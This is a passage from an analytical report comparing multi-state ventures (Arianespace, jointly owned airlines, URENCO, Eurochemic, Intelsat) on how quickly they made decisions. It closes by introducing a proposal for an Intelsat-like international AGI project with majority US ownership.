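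Developing the rocket and its launch pad cost another 3.6 billion euros, which is 72 million per flight over fifty flights or 36 million over a hundred. Amazon has bought eighteen launches for a satellite network that competes with Starlink. If the usual subsidy applied to all eighteen, European taxpayers would contribute roughly 580 to 680 million euros to launching an American company's satellites.

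### Why did Arianespace fall behind?

Slow government decisions caused only part of the delay to Ariane 6. Arianespace could sell launches and set prices quickly, but it could not choose its next rocket, because governments paid for the development. They took two years to settle the dispute over Ariane 6, whereas SpaceX could decide by itself to build and redesign Falcon 9. After the 2014 decision, engineers took more than nine years to reach the first flight, partly because of the pandemic and technical problems. A quicker decision in 2012 would probably have given Europe the same type of rocket somewhat sooner.

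Work-sharing rules raised Arianespace's costs, but it had led the market for decades under them. The rules mattered less when its competitors were a delayed Shuttle and rockets from large American defence contractors. They became a greater disadvantage against SpaceX, which made most of its rocket in-house, partly because Arianespace could not do the same without taking work from countries that had paid for its rocket.

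Europe's small home market explains more. All four Ariane 6 flights in 2025 carried satellites for European public bodies, and four flights a year cannot keep a rocket factory busy. SpaceX had NASA and later the American armed forces as customers. The European preference for Ariane was also loose. When governments renewed the declaration in 2001, Britain stated that buying services from a private operator did not count as a national programme, so a ministry that rented capacity on a private satellite did not have to insist on an Ariane launch. Verdragenbank's *Declaration by certain European governments on the Ariane launcher production phase* contains this statement and Britain's refusal to take on new financial commitments.

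Market size also affected whether reuse was worth developing. Suppose a booster factory costs 200 million euros a year to keep open, and each booster takes 10 million in materials and labour. Developing reuse costs 100 million a year, recovering and refurbishing a booster costs 3 million a flight, and each booster flies ten times.

- With ten flights a year, boosters cost 30 million euros a flight if the company throws them away and 34 million if it reuses them.
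- With a hundred flights a year, they cost 12 million a flight if it throws them away and only 7 million if it reuses them.

Europe's managers had reason to hesitate over reusable rockets. In 2018 Alain Charmeau, then head of ArianeGroup, gave a hypothetical example: with ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, he would build one rocket a year and have no work for his teams. This was also a political problem for governments that funded Ariane partly to get work for their own factories.

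This argument wrongly took the number of launches as fixed. SpaceX expected cheaper launches to create new demand, and when there were too few outside customers it created its own with Starlink. Arianespace had neither the money nor the mandate to build a network of thousands of satellites. Managers still deserve some of the blame, because they and the governments kept to a single-use design after SpaceX had landed and reflown boosters, when Ariane 6 was still years from flying. The small home market and the misjudgement about reuse explain the present gap better than slow decisions or work-sharing do. But SpaceX's early lead came mostly from a cheaper design and simpler production, and work-sharing probably did more harm there.

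Arianespace also looks less like a failure if independence was the main aim. The 1980 declaration tasked the company with meeting the world market's needs. The declaration that succeeded it put guaranteed, independent and affordable access to space for Europe first, according to a French Senate document. Ariane 6 now provides this access at a price governments have so far been willing to pay. They went without it for the year between Ariane 5's last flight and Ariane 6's first.

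### Europe's response

For now, ESA plans to launch Ariane 6 more often. Arianespace aims for nine or ten flights in 2027, according to cash.ch's *Ariane-Rakete kommt in Schwung* (2026), and in September 2026 its chief executive announced orders for about ten launches, its largest batch so far. ESA thinks twelve flights a year are feasible in 2029 with manageable investment (Aviation Week's *ESA Sees 12 Ariane 6 Launches Doable In ’29* (2026)). It is also studying as many as twenty a year, because it expects Europe to run short of launch capacity (Aviation Week's *ESA Studies Doubling Ariane 6 Flight Cadence* (2026)). Every extra flight needs new boosters, engines and upper stages, so governments would have to pay for larger factories. They might also have to pay more in subsidies to keep prices low enough to attract commercial customers.

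ESA has shelved upgrades to Ariane 6, including a lighter upper stage. The money could instead go to a partly reusable successor. ArianeGroup's subsidiary MaiaSpace is developing a small rocket, Maia, with a reusable booster, and a trade union at ArianeGroup has warned that management has no "Plan B" if it fails. Parsonson (2026), in *ArianeGroup has no Plan B*, points out that Maia will carry less than a tonne when SpaceX-style recovery uses part of its fuel, so its main value to ArianeGroup may be as preparation for a larger rocket.

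Governments have also begun to loosen the old arrangements. In November 2022, France, Germany and Italy agreed to review public funding for Ariane 6 and Vega-C in light of market prices and talks with suppliers (EDR Magazine, *Joint Statement of France, Germany and Italy*). They also called for rethinking how countries share production work (SpaceWatch.Global). In July 2025 the governments revised their declaration, and Arianespace and Avio became separate operators, each responsible for its own rocket (Ex Terra, *Two Agreements Mark a New Step for Ariane 6 and Vega-C Exploitation*).

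ESA is also trying competition between new companies. In 2025 it shortlisted five for its European Launcher Challenge: Isar Aerospace and Rocket Factory Augsburg from Germany, PLD Space from Spain, Orbex from Britain, and MaiaSpace. The companies design their own rockets, and ESA buys launches from them and helps pay for larger versions, which is closer to how NASA supported SpaceX. However, much of the money pledged in November 2025 came from countries with a company in the contest. If each government mainly backs its own firm, Europe could end up with several small rockets competing for a home market that has struggled to support one large one.

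## Why did most airlines owned by several states break up?

Arianespace's partners stayed together partly because none of them wanted to pay for a rocket alone. An airline is much easier to replace, because a government can lease a few aircraft, hire experienced crews and start flying within weeks. Kenya founded Kenya Airways on 22 January 1977, when the airline it shared with Uganda and Tanzania was collapsing, and the new carrier first flew on 4 February.

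### Why states shared airlines

An airline has high fixed costs, which a small country has to spread over few passengers. Suppose three countries each need three aircraft for their flights. Each national airline also needs a spare in case one breaks down, so together they need twelve aircraft. A joint airline could fly the same routes with nine aircraft and one or two spares. It could also share engineers, spare engines and foreign sales offices. These savings became more valuable around 1960, when airlines began replacing propeller aircraft with expensive jets.

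A state that left a joint airline also kept its rights to fly abroad, and could give them to a new airline. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled flights there. Governments negotiate most of these permissions, called traffic rights, in pairs, and each usually requires the other's airline to be owned by that country or its citizens. The convention allowed states to set up joint airlines, which could use the rights of all their members if foreign governments accepted this, but the rights still belonged to the individual governments.

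| Airline | Owners at the start | Who had to agree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| East African Airways (1946) | Kenya about two-thirds; Uganda, Tanganyika and Zanzibar the rest | From 1967, the three presidents | Dissolved in 1977 |
| Malaysia-Singapore Airlines (1966) | The two governments equally, with a private and foreign minority | Both governments | Split in 1972 |
| Air Afrique (1961) | Eleven states with 6 per cent each; a French company 34 per cent | The member states' ministers and, on major questions, heads of state | Bankrupt in 2002 |
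| Gulf Air (1974) | Bahrain, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman, 25 per cent each | The four governments as equal owners | Bahrain alone since 2007 |
| Scandinavian Airlines (1951) | Swedish, Danish and Norwegian companies in the ratio 3:2:2 | A board with two directors from each company | Still flying |

### East African Airways

The four territories that became Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania set up East African Airways under British rule. After independence, a 1967 treaty placed the airline under the East African Community, along with the region's railways, harbours and post office. The three countries' presidents formed the Community's highest authority and had to agree on its decisions. In January 1971 Idi Amin seized power in Uganda, and President Nyerere of Tanzania refused to meet him. The three presidents never met as the Community's authority again, though the airline flew for another six years.

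East African Airways had its headquarters in Nairobi, where most of the profitable international traffic also began. Many domestic routes in Tanzania, a large country with scattered towns, lost money. Kenyans therefore felt they were paying for their neighbours' flights, while Tanzanians felt Kenya was getting most of the jobs and tourists. Exchange controls also made it hard to send money from ticket sales in one country to the head office in another. Uganda set up its own airline corporation in May 1976, before the joint airline had collapsed.

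In January 1977 Kenya claimed that its partners owed East African Airways money, and the fleet stopped flying. Tanzania closed its border with Kenya in February and founded Air Tanzania in March. The East African Community collapsed that summer. The partners had no agreed formula for dividing its property, and a Swiss mediator, Victor Umbricht, spent years working one out. Under the 1984 settlement, Kenya took 42 per cent of the Community's assets, Tanzania 32 per cent and Uganda 26 per cent.

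### Malaysia-Singapore Airlines

Singapore left the Malaysian federation in August 1965, but the two countries still shared an airline. Their governments took joint control of it in 1966 with equal stakes, so neither could outvote the other on its own. The minority owners included the British airline BOAC and the Australian airline Qantas.

Malaysia and Singapore wanted different things from their joint airline. Malaysia wanted better domestic services, including to its states on Borneo, which are far from the capital. Singapore is a single city with no domestic routes, so its part of the business could grow only abroad. The governments therefore had to decide whose plans each new aircraft would serve. In 1971 they agreed to split the airline, and on 1 October 1972 two new airlines replaced it. Singapore Airlines kept the headquarters and the long-haul jets, while the Malaysian airline took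 the domestic network.

Malaysia-Singapore Airlines had been profitable before the split, and both successors still fly, Singapore Airlines with about 160 aircraft and Malaysia Airlines with 86. The partners split because each saw a better use for its half, and they gave themselves more than a year to prepare.

### Air Afrique

Eleven former French colonies founded Air Afrique by a treaty signed on 28 March 1961, and it began flying that August. Two French airlines, Air France and UAT, held 34 per cent of it through a joint company and supplied much of the expertise. Most of the eleven states could not have run an intercontinental airline alone.

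Members began to leave Air Afrique within a decade. Cameroon left in 1971 to set up its own airline, and Gabon did the same in 1977. Air Afrique survived both departures and gained new members, but its finances deteriorated. In January 1994 the African governments and France halved the value of the CFA franc, the currency most members used, against the French franc. This doubled the local cost of any debt in foreign currency, including loans for aircraft. Member governments also often failed to pay for their officials' tickets.

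By 2001 Air Afrique had roughly 4,000 staff and fewer than ten aircraft. The heads of state of its member countries agreed to rebuild it around Air France, but air traffic fell after the attacks of 11 September and the plan failed. Air Afrique stopped flying in early 2002.

Leaving Air Afrique did not make a country's market any larger. Air Gabon went bankrupt in 2006, four years after Air Afrique, which Gabon had left. In East Africa, Uganda and Tanzania tried sharing an airline again in 1995, this time with South African Airways. That venture, Alliance Air, had one aircraft and closed in 2000. Uganda liquidated its own national airline the following year and did not revive it until 2019.

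### Gulf Air

Gulf Air began as a private company in Bahrain, with BOAC as an important shareholder. In 1974 Bahrain, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman bought out the other owners and took a quarter each. Bahrain kept the headquarters and the main hub. Dubai never joined, and in 1985 it started its own airline, Emirates, which soon showed that a single Gulf city could run a successful airline.

Three of the four partners also founded airlines of their own before they left.

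| Partner | Its own airline | Founded | Left Gulf Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Qatar Airways | 1993 | 2002 |
| Abu Dhabi | Etihad | 2003 | 2005 |
| Oman | Oman Air | 1993 | 2007 |

Gulf Air was losing about a million dollars a day by the time Oman left. Bahrain is now its only owner, and the airline flies 46 aircraft, compared with about 230 at Qatar Airways.

### How Scandinavian Airlines lasted

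Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) was a consortium, a partnership between companies that remained separate. The national airlines of Sweden, Denmark and Norway had run joint flights to New York since 1946, and in 1951 they combined all their operations. Sweden's company held three-sevenths of the consortium, and the Danish and Norwegian companies each held two-sevenths. Each state owned about half of its national company, and private shareholders owned the rest.

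In 2001 the owners of SAS exchanged their shares for shares in a single listed company. Sweden, Denmark and Norway then held half of it, still in the ratio 3:2:2. Norway sold its last shares in 2018. Sweden and Denmark put in more money during the pandemic, but in June 2022 Sweden refused to invest again, and SAS filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States a month later.

The rescue of SAS wiped out the old shares, which ended Sweden's ownership. Castlelake (an American investment firm), Air France-KLM, the Danish company Lind Invest and the Danish state invested $1.2 billion and together took 86.4 per cent, according to Air France-KLM (2024). A year later Air France-KLM (2025) announced that it would buy out Castlelake and Lind Invest, raising its stake from 19.9 to 60.5 per cent. Denmark would keep 26.4 per cent and its seats on the board.

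Air France-KLM hoped to complete the purchase in the second half of 2026, but in early December it was still waiting for approval from the competition authorities, according to B.T.'s *SAS' kommende ejer planlægger et navneskift* (2026). If they approve it, Scandinavians will lose control of SAS. Air France-KLM, which is changing its name to Aravel Group, has a parent company in Paris that decides routes, fleets and commercial policy for all the group's airlines, according to Air France-KLM (2026).

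SAS has therefore outlasted its original ownership. Three states shared it for 67 years, from 1951 to 2018, longer than any of the four partnerships that broke up. Air Afrique lasted about 41 years and East African Airways 31, while Gulf Air went 28 years before its first owner left.

### Unequal routes and hubs

An airline's hub brings its host country jobs, airport fees and direct flights, while the owners share the airline's losses according to their stakes. Suppose four states own equal stakes in an airline that loses $40 million a year, so each pays $10 million. The host gains $50 million a year from the hub, and the other three gain $15 million, $12 million and $8 million from the airline's flights.

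| Owners remaining | Each pays | Who is better off leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Four | $10 million | The country gaining $8 million |
| Three | $13.3 million | The country gaining $12 million |
| Two | $20 million | The country gaining $15 million |
| The host alone | $40 million | Nobody |

At first only one country had a reason to leave, but each departure raised the bill for those that stayed. The example keeps the total loss constant, but the loss could grow if a departing member took its passengers to a competitor. Gulf Air's owners left one at a time in much this way, though prestige and oil money also encouraged them to start their own airlines.

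SAS also had unequal hubs. Most of its long-haul flights left from Copenhagen, although Sweden owned the largest share. Having the head office in Stockholm partly compensated Sweden, and SAS was often profitable, so its owners had profits to share as well as losses. Partners will probably tolerate unequal hubs when the airline makes money and the disadvantaged partners get something else in return.

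### Unpaid contributions

East African Airways and Air Afrique both had trouble collecting money from their members. A government short of cash may find it easiest to delay paying a joint airline, because its partners share the resulting loss. If one of an airline's eleven equal members fails to pay an $11 million bill, it saves the whole sum and bears only $1 million of the loss as an owner.

When SAS came close to collapse in 1961, after buying its first jets, the three companies that owned it put in new capital. They had little choice, because each was liable for all of the consortium's debts. The private shareholders also had their own money at stake and no diplomatic reason to keep quiet. These protections were gone by 2022, when the Swedish state could lose only what it had invested, and it let SAS go into bankruptcy proceedings.

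### Jobs by nationality

Governments that own an airline together usually expect jobs for their own citizens. Under a national quota, each country gets a certain share of the posts. The quota does little harm while the airline is growing, because managers can correct an imbalance through hiring. It does much more harm when the airline has to shrink. Managers can't simply close the least efficient base or dismiss staff where they have too many, because each government will resist cuts that fall mainly on its own people.

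Air Afrique had more than 400 employees per aircraft in 2001. SAS had about 76 in 2025, according to figures Air France-KLM published that year. SAS buys many services that Air Afrique's own staff provided, so the comparison overstates Air Afrique's inefficiency, but outsourcing could hardly explain the whole gap. It is also unclear how many of the extra jobs came from sharing posts between countries, because airlines with a single state owner were often overstaffed too.

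SAS also had to consider nationality when it assigned jobs. It kept crews in all three countries and negotiated with separate unions in each, which made changes slow and expensive. It could afford this while governments kept most competitors out, but it struggled once budget airlines arrived. Sharing out jobs by country seems to weaken an airline gradually and to become dangerous only when customers can switch to a competitor.

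### Rival airlines and the right to leave

SAS differed most clearly from the others in how its governments treated rival airlines. The SAS governments let it use their traffic rights and mostly kept other national airlines off its international routes. Norway did this even at the expense of a Norwegian company, Braathens SAFE, which had flown to Hong Kong until SAS took over its scheduled long-haul traffic in 1954. Qatar and Oman, by contrast, founded competing airlines while each still owned a quarter of Gulf Air. They had much the same incentive as the Eurochemic members that built their own reprocessing plants.

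It was also easier to leave Gulf Air than SAS. The SAS agreement ran for a fixed period, which the partners extended several times. A company that left would have had to settle its part of the joint debts and rebuild a separate airline from a fleet and workforce that the three countries had combined.

Restricting exit is not always necessary, however. Malaysia and Singapore separated fairly smoothly because they negotiated the division in advance, whereas the East African partners had no such plan and argued for seven years. When Norway sold its SAS shares in 2018, the airline kept flying as before. By then European law let airlines from any country in the common aviation market, which included Norway, fly throughout it, so Norway had no valuable traffic rights to take away. A member's departure does the most damage when it takes traffic, aircraft or legal rights with it.

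### How much can five airlines prove?

These five are the best-known examples, and airlines often become well known because they collapsed or lasted unusually long. The fact that four of the five broke up therefore can't be used to estimate how often joint airlines fail. Adding more cases from the same period helps less than it might seem to. West African Airways and Central African Airways, both founded in 1946, broke up in 1958 and 1967, but their owners were British colonies that became separate countries and, like the owners of the airlines in East Africa and South-East Asia, had not freely chosen their partners.

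Airlines that don't belong to a group of states also fail often. Swissair ran out of money in October 2001, and the Belgian airline Sabena, almost half owned by Swissair, went bankrupt that November, a few months before Air Afrique. A fair test would compare joint airlines with national ones of similar size, from equally rich countries, over the same years, and five cases are too few for that. SAS may also have survived because Sweden, Denmark and Norway were richer and politically closer than most of the other partners, rather than because of its rules.

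SAS had a hub that favoured one member, divided work by country and needed rescuing by its owners, yet it lasted for decades, so none of these was enough to break up a joint airline. There is stronger evidence that rival airlines contributed. Every partnership that broke up had at least one member that started its own carrier, and SAS's governments mostly prevented this. But in Malaysia and Singapore the new airlines were the result of the split. A rival could have helped cause the break-up only where it came first, as in Uganda, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman, and Oman stayed in Gulf Air for fourteen years after founding one.

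## Does a company decide faster than an intergovernmental organisation?

Malaysia and Singapore divided their airline in under two years, while Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania took about seven years to settle who owned the property they had shared. Both groups had owned a business with managers and paying customers, so owning such a business cannot explain the difference in speed.

The company form probably speeds up ordinary business, such as sales that can take managers weeks. It probably does much less to shorten the years governments may take to found a venture, to keep owners from putting off a large investment, or to help members change the terms on which they joined.

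### Founding the venture

| Venture | Time to reach agreement | From agreement to first operation |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | 23 months from the first talks | 8 months |
| URENCO | 12 months from the ministers' outline | 7½ years |
| Eurochemic | One to two years from the 1956 energy study | 8½ years |
| Arianespace | At most 15 months from the French proposal | 4 years |
| Air Afrique | Start of talks unclear | About 5 months |

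Governments reached agreement on the first four ventures within about two years. After that, each venture's timetable depended on what it had to build or buy. Air Afrique could fly in borrowed or leased aircraft, Intelsat inherited a satellite that Comsat had already ordered, and URENCO and Eurochemic needed factories of a kind few people had built. CERN, which has no shareholders, was quicker than either nuclear company. It started its first accelerator in 1957, four years after its members signed its convention.

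Private firms are not especially quick to negotiate their founding agreements either. In *International Joint Ventures in Developing Countries*, Miller, Glen and colleagues (1997) surveyed about 75 ventures between local and foreign companies in six countries. Nearly 85 per cent of the agreements took at least six months to negotiate, and about a fifth took more than eighteen. Intelsat would have been among the slowest fifth, but it had eleven founding members. The managers most often said that the division of shares was difficult to negotiate. Intelsat's founders saved time by postponing their permanent arrangements.

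Miller and colleagues found no relationship between how long partners negotiated and how satisfied they were later, so a quick founding is weak evidence that a venture will work well.

A treaty usually adds a wait for ratification. Eurochemic's convention took effect 19 months after signing and the Treaty of Almelo after 16, while the Treaty of Washington, which covered URENCO's American plant, took 30. Arianespace avoided this wait because its founders registered an ordinary French company and governments supported it by declaration. URENCO's partners started work before their treaty was in force.

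### Ordinary business

The case for a company is strongest here, and it has four parts.

A company's founders give its managers authority in advance. URENCO's managers can find a customer and agree a price without asking a ministry, whereas the staff of an intergovernmental body may have to wait for the next council meeting if a request falls outside the approved programme. Miller and colleagues cite some evidence that private joint ventures do better when their parent companies leave the managers alone.

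When a matter does reach the owners, weighted votes can stop a small owner from delaying it. The company's own revenue also lets it act between annual budgets. A company can hire specialists at market pay and dismiss people it no longer needs, whereas intergovernmental bodies often have fixed pay grades and try to spread posts among their members' citizens. There is little evidence for this last advantage, though, and Air Afrique shows that a company can be overstaffed too.

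Europe's rocket programme is the closest thing to a direct comparison, because the company Arianespace took over a business that ESA had started. Many governments thought ESA's procedures were too rigid to run it. Arianespace soon won orders, but this does not prove that the move to a company was the reason, because delays to the Space Shuttle were also helping to sell Ariane.

The ventures also left different decisions to their managers.

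| Venture | What managers could do alone | When governments or owners came in | Time involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 rules | Choose most contractors | Contracts above $500,000 | Fewer votes needed after 60 days on some early decisions |
| URENCO | Find customers and set prices | Exports outside the three countries | About nine months over Brazil |
| Arianespace | Find customers and set prices | Only if governments objected to a sale | Ten weeks at most |

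URENCO and Arianespace were both national companies overseen by several governments, but their exports followed opposite rules. Every government must approve a URENCO export, so a single government can delay one by not responding. An Ariane sale went ahead unless two-thirds of the governments voted to ban it, so a government that didn't respond in effect allowed it. The governments had good reason to be stricter with URENCO, because enriched uranium is far more dangerous to sell than a satellite launch. Governments could write a rule like Ariane's for an intergovernmental organisation, and they could also give themselves vetoes over a company.

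### Large investments

| Investment | Who decided | Time to operation |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's first global network | Comsat and the owners' committee | About 5 years from the 1964 agreement |
| Eurochemic's plant | The founding governments | 8½ years from the convention |
| First new centrifuges in URENCO's current American expansion | URENCO | At most 3 years from the announcement |
| Second new production line at Almelo | URENCO | About 5 years, if it starts in 2030 |
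| Ariane 6 | European governments | 9½ years, after a two-year dispute |

Most of this time was spent on construction. The governments' dispute over Ariane 6 began in 2012 and took up about a sixth of the time until the rocket's first flight in 2024. URENCO's American expansion was quick partly because it added familiar machines to an existing plant.

URENCO could also pay for the expansion from its own cash, without asking its owners. It did not have this freedom in the years before its first profit in 1983, when taxpayers covered most of its costs. A new company whose product takes years to develop depends on its owners' budgets, much as an intergovernmental organisation does. Arianespace continued to depend on governments for its most important investments, because they paid for each new rocket.

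The number of owners with a veto also matters. Suppose each government has a 90 per cent chance of approving a sensible proposal at the first meeting, whatever the others do.

- With three governments and a unanimity rule, as at URENCO, the chance that the proposal passes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent.
- With thirteen governments and a unanimity rule, as Eurochemic had for a new plant, it is 0.9 multiplied by itself thirteen times, or 25 per cent.
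- With thirteen governments and a two-thirds majority, it is over 99 per cent.

Real governments influence one another and talk before they vote, so these figures are only illustrative. But going from three vetoes to thirteen makes a large difference even when every member is fairly cooperative, and replacing the veto with a majority vote makes an even larger difference. Neither change depends on whether the venture has shareholders.

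### Changing the founding bargain

| Change | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Intelsat's permanent rules | 4 years, 1969 to 1973 |
| Intelsat's privatisation | 5 years from the 1996 proposals |
| Sale of URENCO | 3½ years, then abandoned |
| Division of the East African Community's property | About 7 years |
| Sale of the private Intelsat to investors | 5 months from board approval |
| Sale of the private Intelsat to SES | 15 months from the agreement |

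The table overstates how much faster the private company was, because it measures the two private sales from when a deal was ready but privatisation from when members were still comparing plans. Members were slow to agree on a plan, but carrying it out was quicker. SpaceNews reported that the Assembly, with all 144 governments represented, approved the final plan unanimously in November 2000, and Intelsat completed the transfer on 18 July 2001. This took eight months, which is between the times for the two private sales, and the timetable allowed for some members to pass legislation.

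The members also worked faster once they had agreed on the principle. After the Assembly chose privatisation in 1999, it set up a group of governments and shareholders called the Penang Working Party, according to Energy Daily. The group had to help produce final recommendations by 1 July 2000, for an extraordinary Assembly later that year. The deadline and the small drafting group probably sped up the work more than any change in legal form, since Intelsat was still an intergovernmental organisation at the time.

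The dispute with Washington could have delayed Intelsat's privatisation. SpaceNews reported that while Congress was still considering its privatisation bill, Intelsat's board took steps to convene an emergency meeting of the member governments and an arbitration tribunal. If the tribunal found that the law broke the treaty and the United States did nothing about it, the country might be expelled from Intelsat. The board also told managers to look harder at places outside the United States where the company could be based. Congress passed the bill despite these steps.

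Owners' vetoes cause similar trouble in a company, as URENCO's abandoned sale shows. Disagreements between partners also stall private joint ventures. Miller and colleagues describe a foreign company that formed a venture with an Indian firm but later, under new management, wanted to operate in India alone. The agreement reserved local production and sales for the venture, and the partners had not found a solution by the time of the study. In Turkey, a maker of car parts could export only through its foreign partner, which did not want cheaper Turkish parts to displace its own production.

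Miller and colleagues blame some of these disputes on agreements that were too detailed at the start, because each clause that becomes obsolete has to be renegotiated. They recommend including a procedure for changing the agreement and another for ending the venture. This advice matters more for treaty-chartered companies than for private ones, because several parliaments may have to approve an amendment.

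The best-known evidence against the corporate form comes from Intelsat, whose decision-makers gave slow intergovernmental procedures as a reason to privatise. The announcement of November 2000 promised "streamlined decision-making". But when Conny Kullman, soon to be chief executive, argued for privatisation in a 1998 speech, he mostly gave other reasons. According to Space Daily's *Intelsat Privatization Faces Competitive Global Market* (1998), he stressed that companies with shareholders already held most of Intelsat's equity, and that the number of non-Signatory customers had grown by more than 30 per cent that year. Slow decisions may have mattered, but the owners would have had reasons to privatise even if the board had been quick.

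### Why international organisations decide slowly

*Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) found that, in the long run, international organisations made more decisions when members gave up their individual vetoes and accepted majority or weighted voting. The study covered 30 bodies, half global and half regional, between 1980 and 2011. It counted the decisions that each body's main council or assembly made every year and measured growth against the same body's earlier record, because some bodies, such as the European Union, will always make more decisions than others, such as the International Whaling Commission.

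Sommerer and colleagues cite a count of 266 bodies in 2004, of which 35 per cent required unanimity or consensus, 44 per cent used majority voting and 18 per cent used weighted voting. In *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, Gould (2016) coded the rules of 219 organisations and found an abrupt and widespread rise in consensus decision-making, which she argues makes decisions more opaque. Intelsat's interim committee could vote, but it reached most of its decisions unanimously.

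Sommerer and colleagues found that delegating power to international officials had no independent effect on output, but they counted only decisions by the governments' own main body. If managers can sign a contract without asking the council, the council makes one decision fewer and the organisation looks less productive, although it has become faster. Sommerer and colleagues acknowledge that delegation could replace governments' decisions in this way. Their result is therefore weak evidence against one of the main arguments for a company, that its managers can handle most of the work without asking governments.

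Delegation did correlate with higher output in organisations that gave more access to outside groups, such as companies and campaigners. Extra participants can also slow decisions. Sommerer and colleagues cite research on the European Union which found that a stronger European Parliament reduced the gains from majority voting among governments, presumably because the Parliament also had to agree.

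The number of decisions is also an imperfect measure of speed. A council that passes fifty minor resolutions may still take ten years over the one that matters. Polat's *Constitutions of international organisations*, which compares the rules for debate in more than 110 organisations, warns that limiting discussion speeds up decisions but can reduce their quality and legitimacy. Arianespace's governments might have chosen a better rocket in 2014 if they had argued for longer about reuse, though nothing suggests that they would have.

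### One dominant parent or several?

Management researchers have asked for decades whether a joint venture works better when one parent runs it. *Managing Joint Ventures* (Beamish and Lupton, 2009) reviewed 86 influential articles and found that the answer depends on the setting.

| Study | Ventures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Killing, 1982 | Between firms from developed countries | Shared control hurt performance |
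| Beamish, 1985 | In less developed countries | Shared control was preferable |
| Ding, 1997 | American and Chinese partners | Dominant foreign control improved performance |
| Steensma and Lyles, 2000 | Hungarian firms with Western partners | Unequal ownership made survival less likely |

Killing thought partners should share control of a joint venture only when it needed critical skills from both. Beamish and Lupton reply that a firm would have little reason to start a joint venture without that need. They prefer to split control by expertise, so that one partner might run production and another sales. Intelsat had a similar split, in which Comsat, the most experienced member, managed the satellites, while telephone authorities handled their own ground stations and customers.

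The number of partners may matter more than which one dominates. One of the studies in the review found that ventures with two partners tended to outperform those with three or more. Using data from 80 ventures, García-Canal, Valdés-Llaneza and Ariño found in *Effectiveness of Dyadic and Multi-Party Joint Ventures* that success depended significantly on investment in the relationship when there were two partners, while formal control was pivotal when there were more. A treaty-chartered company usually has several owners, so it probably cannot rely on goodwill in place of clear rules about who decides.

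A venture also suffers when its owners compete with each other. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (Park and Russo, 1996) followed joint ventures in the electronics industry and found that those whose partners competed outside the agreement were significantly less likely to survive. Eurochemic and Gulf Air fit this pattern. *Improving Governance in Joint Ventures* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, surveyed companies and reported that as many as a third of failed ventures had problems partly caused by boards without clear decision rights, disciplined procedures or commitment to the venture. BCG sells advice to such companies, so this figure deserves some caution.

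Most of these researchers measured survival, profit or managers' satisfaction, not how long decisions took. A dominant parent company could speed up a venture's decisions and still run it badly for the other owners. The results also come from private firms, which can usually sell their stake in a venture or close it more easily than governments can.

### Intelsat compared with itself

Intelsat changed its manager, its voting rules and its legal form at different times, which helps to separate their effects.

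| Period | Manager | Votes of the largest owner | Global satellite rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1973 | Comsat | 61 per cent at first | None |
| 1973–1979 | Comsat, while Intelsat built up its own executive | At most 40 per cent | None |
| 1979–1988 | Intelsat's own executive | At most 40 per cent | None yet |
| 1988–2001 | Intelsat's own executive | At most 40 per cent | PanAmSat, then several |
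| After 2001 | Managers of a private company | Depended on shares | Several |

The interim period offers the best evidence that a company decides quickly, since Intelsat covered the world within five years. The cause could have been its private American manager, its dominant American owner, or the availability of American rockets and a satellite already on order. Comsat went on managing the system after the vote cap took effect in 1973, so the years from then until 1979 could in principle show how much its votes had mattered. Testing this would require the dates on which the board received and approved each satellite proposal. Launch dates alone would not be enough, because later satellites were larger and took longer to build.

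Intelsat was an intergovernmental organisation with investors from 1964 to 2001, so its legal form cannot explain differences between its early and later years in that period. Its privatisation in 2001 is a better test, but the results were mixed. The private company's board could approve a sale without asking 148 governments. However, the owners had expected a public share offering within a year of privatisation, which had still not happened when they sold the company in 2005, and Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

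Broader research on privatisation is more favourable. In 1994 William Megginson, Robert Nash and Matthias van Randenborgh compared 61 companies in 18 countries before and after their governments sold shares to the public. On average, the companies became more profitable and efficient, and their sales and investment rose. But most had belonged to a single government, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of removing vetoes held by many governments. The researchers also did not measure how quickly the companies made decisions, and governments may have chosen to sell their most promising companies.

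### Form, owners, vetoes and competition

In these cases, speed depended most clearly on whether governments could veto a decision. URENCO had the same legal form and the same owners when it quickly expanded its American plant and when its sale collapsed. Its board could approve the expansion without the governments, but the sale needed the consent of owners who wanted different things. Arianespace could sell a launch quickly because it didn't need governments to agree, but it had to wait for them to choose its next rocket. Eurochemic was also a company, but any of its governments could veto a larger plant.

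A dominant owner can speed up decisions when the rules let it act, as Comsat could on ordinary matters with its majority in Intelsat. However, URENCO invests quickly without a majority owner, and a majority is not always enough to decide. France could not choose Ariane 6 alone, even though French shareholders held more than half of Arianespace, because other governments were also paying for the rocket.

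The company form makes it easier to keep governments from vetoing ordinary business, since everyone expects managers to sell things and boards to approve budgets. Governments could give an international organisation's director the same powers, but they rarely do so as fully. They may also choose companies mainly for work they already agree on, such as selling a finished rocket, and ordinary organisations for matters they expect to argue about. Companies would then look faster even if the form made no difference. The record of a few famous ventures is not enough to rule this out, because no two groups of governments did the same job at the same time, one with a company and the other without. It also does not show how many proposals managers dropped because they expected a veto.

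Competition gives owners a reason to hurry but does not make them agree. European governments still took two years to choose Ariane 6 while SpaceX was winning customers, and Intelsat's members took fifteen years to choose privatisation after Reagan ended its protection from competition. Competition does make delay more damaging. Intelsat's board had worked under the same voting rules since 1973, but the recorded complaints about slowness come from the 1990s, when a broadcaster tired of waiting could go to PanAmSat instead.

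## What would an Intelsat for AI look like, and who would control it?

MacAskill wants the United States to own 52 per cent of a joint AGI project, a majority similar to Comsat's in Intelsat's first years. He set out this plan in January 2026 in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which he calls more like work in progress than Forethought's usual publications. In a March 2025 paper, he and Hadshar had recommended Intelsat as one model to consider, but left open who should join, how they should vote and whether such a project was desirable at all.

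### What Intelsat is meant to prove

MacAskill and Hadshar call the early Intelsat a "proof of concept" because they think it showed that governments could build a strategically important commercial technology together and get most of what they wanted from it. They point to its quick global coverage and to the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, which started only in 1971 and stayed tiny.

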